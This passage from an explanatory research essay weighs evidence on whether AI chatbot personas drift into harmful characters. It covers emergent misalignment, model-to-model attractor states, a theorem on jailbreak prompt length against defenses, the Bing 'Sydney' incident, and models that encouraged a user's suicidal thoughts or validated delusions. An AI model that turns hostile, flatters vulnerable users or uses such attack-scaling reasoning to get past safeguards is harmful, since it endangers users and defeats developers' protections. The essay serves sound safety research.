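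So the architecture doesn't fix the direction of drift, and developers can influence it. Post-training can even affect text the assistant isn't supposed to write. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decided whether the user would give it a probability puzzle or ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model prefers the puzzle. When it completed the user's sentence about how the coin landed, it wrote the side that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model before post-training usually gave the two sides about equal chances.

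That is encouraging for Kulveit's prediction but doesn't confirm it. The same researchers brought out the paperclip-maker in Claude Opus 4 with a few words, so the stock villain was still available in 2025. They also raise the possibility that the model is simulating a whole story, perhaps one like *Breaking Bad*, in which a decent person gradually becomes corrupt. Training a better assistant might not remove this possibility. The danger would come from the plot, and examining the assistant's character at the start would reveal nothing wrong because it would have no hidden bad intentions. This strengthens Nardo's argument from stories, which no longer has to assume a villain in disguise. Marks and colleagues present the story view as one among several and don't claim to have observed such a change.

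### Narrow training that brings out a broad persona

The best evidence that bad traits occur together is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. As Marks and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then generated text expressing desires to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples mentioned neither. Training on wrong answers to medical questions can have a similar effect.

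Marks and colleagues explain this with the same reasoning as Nardo's mixture. Training on an example raises the weight of the characters who would have produced it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a careful programmer a weight of 98%, a careless one 1.9% and a malicious one 0.1%. The careful programmer leaves a security hole in 0.1% of programs, the careless programmer in 5% and the malicious programmer in 50%. After the model trains on one insecure program, the malicious programmer's weight rises to 21%, and after two it rises to 84%. This also makes the model more likely to show the malicious programmer's other bad behavior.

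If this account is right, training on insecure code shouldn't cause broad misbehavior when the user asks for such code, for example to teach a class. All three programmers would write it on request, so the example is no evidence of malice. Researchers tested this by adding such requests to the same training examples, a method known as inoculation prompting, and the broad misbehavior didn't appear. If bad code simply damaged the model, it would be hard to explain why changing the request makes such a difference.

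Wang and colleagues (2025) found evidence inside GPT-4o as well. They looked for features, meaning patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts, that became more active after this kind of training. The feature that most strongly controlled the misbehavior, which they named "toxic persona", also became active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this feature and better when they weakened it. The training seems to have brought out a type of character that the model had already learned.

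These results support part of Nardo's case. A model can reverse many traits at once after evidence about only one of them, as we would expect if a character's opposite is easy to specify once the character has been specified. But the researchers supplied the bad examples and changed the model's parameters permanently. The experiments therefore show that bad evidence can lead a model to a broadly bad character, but they don't measure how often a well-trained model would produce the first piece of bad evidence by itself. Traits can also change together when the new character isn't bad. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

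### Where models end up when they talk to each other

Conversations between two copies of a model are a more direct test, because no user intervenes. If waluigis were attractors, these conversations should end in hostility, deceit or something similarly unpleasant.

In the best-known result, models drifted towards spiritual language rather than a bad character. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a long safety report quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2025), describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Conversations between instances of Claude moved towards profuse gratitude and then towards increasingly abstract, joyous and meditative language. *Primers • Claude 4*, a set of technical notes, reports that 90% to 100% of open-ended conversations ended this way. In one example, the two speakers exchange praying-hands emojis and the word "Namaste" before falling into "perfect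 stillness".

Anthropic also saw this in tests where it had given models specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns, according to a figure quoted by a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic had not observed any comparable state. We don't know from this figure how many of the 13% began with a harmful role, so we can't calculate a return rate. It does suggest that the pull towards bliss was strong enough to compete with an assigned task.

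Limited memory is an unlikely cause. If each turn filled a page, 50 turns would come to about 20,000 tokens, a tenth of Claude Opus 4's window, so both copies could still see the whole conversation. A conversation may also stop long before it reaches any long-run state. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 end its conversations, it ended those with another copy of itself at turn 7 on average.

In a later post, *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, Nardo offered three explanations for the result. Nardo found it most plausible that each turn pushes some property of the conversation a little further in the same direction. The two copies might become simpler, more certain, more preoccupied with the conversation itself or harder to contradict, and "everything is one" scores highly on all four. The second explanation is that the models prefer this state. In the replies, one reader pointed out that Claude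 had called the transcripts joyous when Anthropic showed them to it. Another answered that calling a state joyous is different from steering towards it, and that Claude's choices between tasks favor practical work such as designing a cheap water filter. The explanation Nardo ranked last is that models resort to spiritual language when they reach their limits. One version does involve memory, in that spiritual language is supposed to need less context.

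None of these explanations is evidence of a hidden character. According to the first, the conversation moves in one direction because each reply slightly exaggerates the one before it, so the outcome depends on which quality the model tends to exaggerate. The conversation would end in harmony if the model tends to agree, but could end in a quarrel if it tends to take offense.

In later experiments, conversations between models ended up in other states. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), aryaj, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan describe one pair of copies that became a "policy factory", correcting the figures in each other's tables. Another pair began by reflecting on being an AI, moved on to ever more elaborate metaphors, and then spent 30% to 50% of its turns saying goodbye. They also tested Olmo, an open model, at several stages of its training. By turn 2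 to 11, some versions were alternating between two empty assistant phrases, much like the repetitive traps that Nardo conceded a luigi can fall into. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, an informal write-up of a weekend's experiments, describes pairs of Claudes that argued about which of them was the real one, and others that worked out that a program was connecting them and greeted its human operator.

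Claude isn't the only model that reaches the bliss state. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted conversations into six phases, the last two of which count as bliss. Copies of Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached it before the conversation was half over and stayed there, though some other conversations never reached it. Staying for the second half of one conversation suggests that the state is sticky, which is a much weaker claim than that it is absorbing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the sorting on a scale designed around the bliss state, so a conversation that turned nasty might not have stood out.

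*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports a broader comparison, in which seven models debated 20 controversial topics with copies of themselves and with each other. Conversations between copies settled into stable regions that depended on the model, not the topic. Conversations between different models usually ended between the two models' regions. We would expect this if training determines the direction of drift. If limited memory or a villain hidden in every model determined it, all the models would have drifted the same way.

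*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* also reports emotion scores for the text. Admiration rose between the early and late parts of the conversations for four of six models and fell slightly for the other two.

| Model | Admiration, early | Admiration, late |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.059 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.064 | 0.161 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.026 | 0.136 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.046 | 0.097 |
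| Grok 4.1 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Nemotron | 0.028 | 0.019 |

Anger stayed very low, even though the models were debating subjects that people get angry about. Its late scores were 0.006 for Claude Haiku, 0.004 for Grok 4.1 and 0.002 for both GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite.

Low anger doesn't rule out a polite waluigi, and a few dozen turns are far fewer than the endless run the conjecture describes. Still, a villain who takes over and stays should be visible in some of these conversations, but the most common changes were towards agreement and praise. That could be a separate problem when a chatbot talks to a human, because a chatbot that admires everything its user writes will also admire a bad plan, even if it was never a villain in disguise.

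## Separating what an attacker can do from what happens unprompted

Much of the evidence people cite for collapse involves an attacker, unlike conversations between two copies of a model. A jailbreak is user input designed to make a model act against its training or instructions, and a successful one can replace a polite assistant with a hostile character in a single reply. This closely resembles the turn Nardo described. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) cites Nardo's post both for the idea that a model is a mixture of characters and for jailbreaks that make it imitate a harmful one.

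A jailbreak only shows that some input brings out a bad character, while the claim about collapse is that the model gets there by itself. Jailbreaks do support one condition of the claim, that a bad character has some probability at the start. But they don't measure how often the model slips into that character unprompted, because the attacker picked the input for its effect from an enormous number of possible inputs.

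*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "intentional" context, which comes from someone trying to change the model's position, and "non-intentional" context, which builds up as the model reads or does research without anyone trying to persuade it. Only results from non-intentional context are evidence about drift, because the others show the effects of an attack.

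### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf and colleagues prove a general result about attacks. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behavior, such as politeness, and judge a model by the average score of its next sentence. They then write the model as a mixture of two components:

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved component, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Each component can combine many characters. The formula applies to whole texts rather than single sentences, so it describes a model that picks one component at the start and uses it throughout. The weights are updated by Bayes's rule as text accumulates. The average score of P₋ must also stay below a fixed negative number after every possible prompt, which excludes, for example, a component that misbehaves only in its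 opening sentence.

The components P₋ and P₊ are β-distinguishable if a sentence written by P₋ provides, on average, more than β nats of evidence that P₋ wrote it rather than P₊, however much text comes before it. The evidence is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio between P₋ and P₊, given all the preceding text. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The theorem states that for any ε above zero, there is a prompt of

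(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences

that brings the model's average score to within ε of that of P₋. So if we can split a model up in this way, a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behavior of nonzero probability. Making the bad component rarer doesn't help much, because the length depends only on the logarithm of α. Cutting α by a factor of a thousand adds just 6.9/β sentences.

The proof starts with n sentences sampled from P₋. On average, each sentence adds more than β nats of evidence for P₋ over P₊, so the average total is more than nβ nats, and at least one text must provide at least that average. When that text is the prompt, it is more than e^(nβ) times as probable under P₋ as under P₊, so by Bayes's rule it multiplies the odds of P₋ by the same factor. If n is large enough, the model's distribution over the next sentence is nearly that of P₋, which scores badly after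 any prompt.

An attacker can't extract P₋ from the model and use it to generate the prompt. As a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues used a copy of the chatbot Llama 2 13B that they had trained to express one bad trait. They estimated that about three sentences from the copy would make the original express the trait, close to the number needed in practice. By their measure, each sentence provided about 20 nats of evidence, meaning it was roughly 500 million times as probable under the copy as under the original. Some of that difference probably reflects style rather than character. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the numbers are weak evidence about current chatbots.

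### An example with numbers

Suppose that α is one in a million and each sentence of the attacker's prompt provides 0.5 nats of evidence for the bad component.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.015% |
| 20 | 2.2% |
| 28 | 55% |
| 37 | 99% |

The prompt has to overcome odds of a million to one, or 13.8 nats, so it needs 28 sentences to reach even odds. Another nine sentences bring the weight to 99%. The theorem's formula, with ε at 0.01, gives 40 sentences.

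Suppose the window has room for only 20 sentences. The attacker can keep writing, but each new sentence pushes out an old one, and the weight stays near 2%. A limited window therefore keeps bad text from establishing the bad character, even though it also keeps good conduct from ever ruling that character out. An earlier version under the same title (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) suggests limiting the length of interactions as a safety measure for this reason.

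Current windows are far too large to offer this protection. At 20 tokens per sentence, even GPT-3's window held about 100 sentences. A million-token window would hold 50,000 sentences, or 25,000 nats of evidence, so it could stop this attacker only if α were below about 10^−10,857. Larger windows can lengthen the wait for an unprompted turn, as in Shlomi's example, but they also give attackers room for longer prompts.

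If the same model writes all the text itself and forgets nothing, the expected weight of the bad component stays at one in a million, the figure in Hebbar's example, so the chance that the weight ever reaches one half is at most two in a million. An attacker with the right 28 sentences succeeds every time. The two-in-a-million limit doesn't apply to those sentences, because the expected weight is only sure to stay constant when the text is drawn from the model's own predictions.

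Training could make a persona less likely to collapse unprompted but easier for an attacker to break. Wolf and colleagues found that a model's β was about five times as large after post-training as before. They conjecture that post-training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behavior. Suppose it cut α in our example from 10^−6 to 10^−9 and raised β from 0.5 to 2.5. The model would be a thousand times less likely to start out in the bad component, but an attacker would need only nine sentences instead of 28. A developer who saw the jailbreaks get shorter might wrongly conclude that the persona had become less stable for ordinary users.

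### When the model replies

In a conversation, the model's replies also go into the window. At first they come almost entirely from the good component, so they are evidence for it. A user who asks for an insult and gets a polite refusal has made the next insult a little less likely. Wolf and colleagues prove, under somewhat stricter conditions, that an attacker can still succeed but needs more text. In simplified form:

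user's sentences = length for a single prompt + (β′/β) × sentences in the replies + a margin

Here β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence that the good component's sentences provide in its favor. The margin allows for one extra sentence per turn and for replies that provide unusually strong evidence. Estimates of β′/β for Llama 2 range from 1.5 to 3, so the attacker could need up to three sentences to offset each sentence of a reply.

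If β and β′ are both 0.5 in our example, ten replies of three sentences each lengthen the required attack by 30 sentences, to a total of 58 before adding the margin. The user has to supply all of them. Without an attacker, the replies keep adding evidence for the good component until the window is full. So the model in the theorem usually becomes more settled in its good persona until then, even though people might cite the theorem as evidence for collapse.

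Two other defenses also lengthen the attack. Instructions placed before the conversation lengthen it roughly in proportion to their length, and in the Llama 2 experiment they delayed the change in behavior by about one sentence. A developer can also have the model write several replies and show only the best-behaved one. Choosing from 100 replies adds ln(100)/β sentences to the attack, or about nine in our example.

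Once the bad component has more than half the weight, most replies come from it and help the attacker. The 2023 version also proves that a model turned bad by an attack stays bad for a stretch at least proportional to the attack's length, even if the later text favors the good component as strongly as possible. After a 100-sentence attack in our example, the bad component is 36 nats ahead, and getting back to even odds would take 73 good sentences of equal strength, which the model is unlikely to write itself.

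Much of this persistence comes from the definition of P₋, which is bad on average after every prompt, just as Shlomi's waluigi printed only Bs after its first one. The result is therefore weak evidence for Nardo's view that a bad persona lasts, and we can't use it to estimate how often a real model would return to good behavior.

### Ignoring the prompt or switching characters

Johannes Treutlein, an AI safety researcher, argued in a forum discussion of the paper that its result depends mostly on the mixture assumption. Under this assumption, whether the speaker is good or bad is hidden but fixed from the start, and the model infers it from the text by Bayes's rule.

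Treutlein's counterexample is a model that ignores its prompt and writes each sentence with a one-in-a-million chance of it being bad. Bad behavior always has a nonzero probability, and good and bad sentences can be as different as we like. Yet the chance of another bad sentence stays at one in a million, however many the prompt already contains. The theorem doesn't apply because this model can't be split into two components of which one is always bad. A real model doesn't ignore its whole prompt, but it might ignore the sentences that matter to the attacker.

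The assumption also fails if a character can change partway through the text. Suppose that in our example the bad character has a 10% chance of turning into the good one after each sentence, and the good one never changes. The attack then needs 37 sentences instead of 28 to reach even odds, and the bad character's weight never exceeds 75%, however long the prompt is. With a 40% chance, the weight would fall from the start, because the switching would outweigh the evidence each sentence added. In a model like this, a high chance of returning to the good character would make jailbreaks harder as well as recovery quicker.

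Switching in the other direction, from good to bad, would matter more for drift. In Wolf and colleagues' mixture, a good character never becomes bad, and the text only reveals which component was producing it all along. If a model has learned from stories that decent people sometimes become corrupt, it can turn bad in a way the theorem leaves out.

Treutlein did see some value in the paper. People who discuss the Waluigi effect often assume that a model performs this kind of inference internally, and the theorem holds for such a model. Read this way, the theorem makes their argument precise but gives no new reason to accept the assumption.

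### How evidence for a persona adds up in real models

Whether models do anything like this is something researchers can measure. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave open models between zero and 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They then measured the chance that the next answer would fit it too. In slightly changed notation, their formula is

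log-odds of the persona = b + c × N^(1 − d)

where N is the number of examples, b reflects the persona's starting weight, c is the strength of the evidence and d is a discount. If d is zero, every example counts equally, as Bayes's rule requires for independent examples of equal strength. If d is between zero and one, each further example counts for less than the one before.

As examples accumulated, the chance of a matching answer stayed low at first, rose steeply and then leveled off, as the formula predicts. The formula's predictions for data left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured values, and it also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become more likely than not. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity changed this number. It shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, as a change in the starting weight would.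 Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, needed only a few examples to switch.

The discount can greatly lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If d were 0.5 in our example, evidence would grow with the square root of the number of sentences, and reaching even odds would take 764 sentences instead of 28. The attack would still be possible. Wolf and colleagues show that their theorem holds under this kind of discounting, with longer prompts, because the total evidence still grows without limit.

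Another kind of discounting would limit how much evidence can accumulate. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, had models track dice and other random sources whose odds changed over time. The models' updates resembled Bayes's rule, but the rule matched them better if it discounted older evidence by a constant factor at each step, as Gupta and colleagues had found with coins. With a factor of 0.9 in our example, the evidence could never total more than 5 nats, so the bad component's weight would never exceed 0.015%, however long the prompt was. But a single sentence that supplied 20 nats of evidence would still make the bad component dominant.

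Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over 100 random sets of examples, so a single conversation may not follow it. Their models also answered only yes-or-no questions in the main tests. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, found a similar pattern in freer text. G. had Llama 3.1 70B write in the voice of characters such as a pirate and a dragon, then measured how improbable each token was under the same model in its normal assistant role. The tokens were improbable at first and became less so as the text went on, as we would expect if the model started with a strong prior for the assistant that gradually weakened.

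Other work finds larger departures from Bayes's rule:

- *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B changed its internal estimates by about the right amount early in a series of repeated games and by too little later on.
- Samanta and colleagues found that larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity from a conversation, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions based on it. A model could therefore recognize a character fairly accurately and still not act as the mixture formula requires.
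- Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, conclude from a range of tests that language models generally violate Bayes's rule when they update beliefs in context.

A persona shifts roughly as Bayes's rule predicts, with evidence adding up until the model switches, but the size of the shift often differs from the prediction. The rule is accurate enough to explain why attacks can succeed suddenly. Predicting whether a persona will change unprompted would require the exact weight of a very unlikely character after thousands of replies, and the rule isn't accurate enough to calculate that.

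Treutlein's suggestion that a model might ignore part of its prompt also has some support. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful text the same and changed only whether the context presented it as behavior to continue or as material to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave bad answers to a broad set of other questions less than 1% of the time when the text was presented as material to consult, and 30 to 32 percentage points more often when it was presented as behavior to continue. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no such difference.

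The mixture account could explain this as good Bayesian inference, since quoting a villain is poor evidence of being one, but the effect of quantity is harder to explain. Under the theorem, the right kind of text should keep getting more effective as it gets longer. In Gemini, however, the finance version of the effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened as more were added, because the model refused more often. Several open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples.

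The most relevant test of collapse used conversations in which the assistant appeared to have already given a series of harmful answers. Unless the context also asked Gemini or Grok to carry on in the same way, at most 4.8% of their answers to unrelated questions were bad. With that request, Gemini's rate rose by about 45 percentage points. The researchers wrote the harmful answers themselves, so the result doesn't show how often a model would start misbehaving on its own. It does suggest that these two models can have several bad acts in their context and still answer the next question in their usual persona most of the time, whereas Nardo's argument requires a single bad act to be nearly conclusive evidence of a bad character.

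## Measuring drift in ordinary long conversations

To learn how a model behaves without an attacker, researchers have to follow ordinary conversations and record how far the persona has moved, whether early text has left the window, and whether the movement levels off or reverses. Without knowing how full the window was, we can't connect the drift to forgetting. The recording also has to continue past the point of greatest drift so that we can estimate the rate at which the persona returns.

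Asking a chatbot about its character during a conversation could reinforce its persona and distort the measurement of drift, because the question becomes part of the conversation. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating long dialogues between personas, avoids this by asking in separate calls that are not added to the conversation. The model answers a fixed set of questions at the start. Before each later turn, a copy of the model receives the same system prompt and the conversation so far, and answers the same questions again. Drift is the distance in meaning between the new answers and the original ones. This distance doesn't measure whether a change is harmful, so an assistant that turned into a poet could score the same as one that turned into a blackmailer.

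### The Bing chatbot in February 2023

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to testers on 7 February 2023, and within about a week they were posting conversations in which it had turned hostile. One tester asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that it was 2022 and the film wasn't out yet. When the tester disagreed, it called them a bad user and suggested they apologize. Kevin Roose, a reporter for the *New York Times*, talked to it for two hours. It said its name was Sydney, told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

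On 15 February, Microsoft reported that chats of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or lead to responses in a tone the company hadn't intended. It added that very long chats could confuse the model about which questions it was answering. Two days later, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It relaxed the limits slightly the following week and further in later months.

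Microsoft attributed Bing's behavior to long conversations, but not necessarily to the deletion of earlier text from the context window. Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, whose standard window held 8,192 tokens. Fifteen exchanges of 200 tokens each would use only 3,000 tokens, although search results and hidden instructions would add to that. Roose's conversation may have exceeded the window, but the quarrel about *Avatar* took only a few replies and almost certainly didn't.

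Even in one of the famous cases, the chatbot returned to its normal persona for one reply, contrary to Nardo's claim that it never turned polite again. Near the end of their conversation, Roose asked it for help buying a rake. With all the recent drama still in its context window, the chatbot gave ordinary shopping advice with links, then went back to declaring its love.

Because users choose which conversations to publish, many recoveries could go unseen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bing turned hostile in 1,000 conversations. The user stopped at once in 600 of them and carried on in the other 400, and Bing became polite again in 360 of those 400. If users posted 10% of the conversations that ended badly but only 1% of those that ended well, the public would see 64 conversations without a recovery and about four with one. A random dozen of these would have about an even chance of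 including no recoveries. Microsoft's limit then made better evidence impossible to collect, because nobody could watch a hostile Bing for another fifty replies.

### Instructions that lose their influence

In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced a repeatable test to replace anecdotal evidence of drift. They wrote 100 system prompts that told a model, for example, to play a character, remember certain facts or always reply in French. They paired each prompt with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the question was about visiting London as a tourist, and the program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French.

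Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from 2023, talked to each other for eight rounds, each with a different system prompt. In each round, the researchers replaced the latest message to one copy with the probe question and scored its answer. Across 200 random pairs of prompts, the copy followed its own prompt less and less, and the decline was significant within eight rounds. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt.

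The copy also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen, presumably because the partner's messages were full of examples of the prompted behavior. That kind of imitation could make an assistant either ruder or more polite, depending on how its partner behaves.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention to the system prompt was fading. They tracked one attention head (one of the many units that compute attention) in LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model from the same family, through 12 conversations. The share of its attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply between turns.

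Simple dilution would produce a different pattern. If a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the system prompt's share would fall with every new token, including those the model generates. A 50-token system prompt would get 10% of the attention in a 500-token conversation and 1.25% in a 4,000-token one.

They explain the difference geometrically. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. They prove that, in a simplified model, if the system prompt's arrows lie in a narrow cone and the attention heads don't push arrows out of it, everything the model writes by itself stays in or near that cone. A user's words can point in other directions and widen the cone.

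They also prove that enough random user tokens will almost certainly widen the cone to fill the whole space. The proof requires more than four tokens per dimension. LLaMA2-chat-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so the guarantee starts at about 32,800 tokens, eight times the model's context window. Only a weaker result about partial widening could therefore apply to an eight-round conversation.

If this explanation is right, the drift comes from the other speaker's text, and the model's own text causes almost none of it. Nardo, by contrast, argues that the model turns bad because of its own writing.

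The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, split-softmax, forces the model to pay more attention to the system prompt. If the prompt's current share is π, then

new share = π^k, with k between 0 and 1,

and the rest of the text gets proportionally less. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The method needs no retraining, but it has a cost. The more strongly they applied it, the worse the model did on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, when they asked it exam questions in the middle of a conversation. For the same loss on the exam, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as repeating the system prompt did, averaged over 16 turns. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later.

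This success is only weak evidence that fading attention caused the drift, because forcing a model to attend to an instruction would probably make it follow that instruction more closely whatever the cause of the drift. Li and colleagues present the causal link as a hypothesis.

### Drift in a window that never fills

Fading attention differs from the mechanism Demski proposed, which depends on old text having left the context window. A model's attention to a system prompt can fade only while the prompt is still in the window.

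Commenter Chris van Merwijk agreed with Demski's argument but asked whether the limited window was the only cause. He recalled bad characters emerging too early in GPT-3, but was not relying on a measurement. Neel Nanda doubted that deleting tokens mattered much and asked where anyone did it in practice.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured drift in seven models told to play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001*. Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large collection of real chats. Some were interviews with the character, and others consisted of ordinary requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers tested the model with the same sets of questions.

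The models gradually lost their characters' knowledge, style and personality, especially when the user asked for practical help. None of the conversations came close to filling the context window.

| Model | Longest conversation (tokens) | Window (tokens) | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64,000 | 131,000 | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75,000 | 131,000 | 57% |
| Nemotron 8B | 60,000 | 131,000 | 46% |
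| Nemotron 49B | 96,000 | 131,000 | 73% |
| Qwen3 4B | 110,000 | 262,000 | 42% |
| Qwen3 30B | 109,000 | 262,000 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87,000 | 1,000,000 | 9% |

Deleting old text can't have caused this drift, because no text had been deleted. Van Merwijk's suspicion was right, at least for personas assigned by a system prompt.

The direction of the drift also fits poorly with the 2023 claim. On a standard personality questionnaire, the answers of models playing characters such as HAL and Lestat moved away from the characters' answers and towards those of the same model with no character assigned. At first, the models in character were more likely than the plain model to go along with harmful requests, but they refused more of them as the conversations went on and ended up close to the plain model. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Yan and colleagues (2024) likewise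 found that models forget the constraints a user has set and eventually return to their default way of responding.

Deletion might still add to the drift in much longer runs. Replaying the same conversation with windows of different sizes could test this. If deletion matters, the persona should start to drift sooner when the window is smaller.

Agents that do fill their context windows provide some indirect evidence. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes broke down after, for instance, assuming that an order had arrived early. The researchers concluded that a full memory wasn't directly responsible, because progress usually stalled well after the memory had filled up. That timing is consistent with Demski's argument, which predicts a long delay between the window filling and the persona changing. But the agents mostly went off on tangents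 or abandoned the job, which looks more like confusion than a change of character.

Demski's argument could also work even if nothing is deleted from the context window, provided that evidence of good conduct loses influence as it ages, as old coin flips did in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. But evidence of a bad act would lose influence too, so this version also makes recovery easier.

### Locating the assistant inside the model

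A model that loses an assigned character can fall back on its trained assistant persona. The claim that collapse is inevitable is about this assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for it inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, from consultant and jester to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of another model. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers that didn't express the role and averaged the activations over the rest. They also collected answers from each model in its normal state. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

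Assistant Axis = average for the normal assistant − average for all fully played roles

The result is an axis, which is a direction in activation space. A model's position on the axis is how far its current activations extend in that direction, so a high value means the model is behaving much like its usual self.

This is close to the main way in which the roles differ. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction along which the role averages varied most and found a similar one in every model, with bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The normal assistant was almost at the edge of this range. Gemma is the only one of the three models with a public version from before post-training, and that version had nearly the same main directions. Post-training seems to have placed the assistant along directions the model had already learned from ordinary text, much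 as the mixture view would predict.

Adding a multiple of the axis to a model's activations changed its behavior. Normally, Qwen introduced itself as a language model even when a prompt told it to be a debugger. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. So the text produced furthest from the assistant end looks more like the spiritual language of two Claudes talking to each other than like a villain's speech.

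### Which conversations move the assistant

Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user. For each pairing of a tested model and a simulated user, they generated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The assistant drifted slightly but stayed within its normal range when it helped with code or writing. It drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

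The assistant had no system prompt in these conversations, so fading attention to one can't explain the drift. Deletion of earlier messages can't explain it either, at least in Llama 3.3 70B, whose context window holds about 128,000 tokens. The 15 questions and 15 replies would total only 12,000 tokens even if each filled a page.

The drift depended mostly on what the user had just written. A statistical model given only the user's latest message could explain 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the assistant in place. It moved away when users disclosed painful feelings, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed it to say what being an AI is like.

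If the latest message matters more than the assistant's previous position, a change of subject should usually bring the assistant back to its normal range. Its slip rate would be high in some conversations and its return rate high in others, so an average over all of them would be inaccurate for both kinds. But a user's messages also depend on what came before. A user who has spent ten turns on machine consciousness will probably ask about it again, which can keep the assistant outside its normal range even if the model itself has little tendency to stay there.

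### From drift to harm

A model can move away from the assistant persona without becoming harmful. Lu and colleagues started conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a harmless question, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model went along with the harmful request. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

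Attacks that use a jailbreak to assign a harmful persona succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without a jailbreak, the same requests got harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

A few longer conversations show that ordinary drift can also end in harm. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. The model was cautious at first, but its position on the axis slowly fell, and it eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. In another, Qwen told a user with a growing delusion about AI sentience that they were "touching the edges of something real", even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. Neither user had tried to jailbreak the model. Both models agreed with a vulnerable person when they should have objected. Their replies were dangerous but not hostile, so a search for waluigis could miss them.

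Lu and colleagues then prevented the activations from moving too far, a method they call activation capping. If h is the list of activations at some layer, v is the axis (scaled to length one) and τ is the lowest position allowed, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on the axis. Say the minimum is 10. A position of 12 stays as it is, while a position of 7 goes up to 10. Nothing else about the activations changes. They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions across all the answers they had collected, which was close to the normal assistant's average, and applied the rule at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

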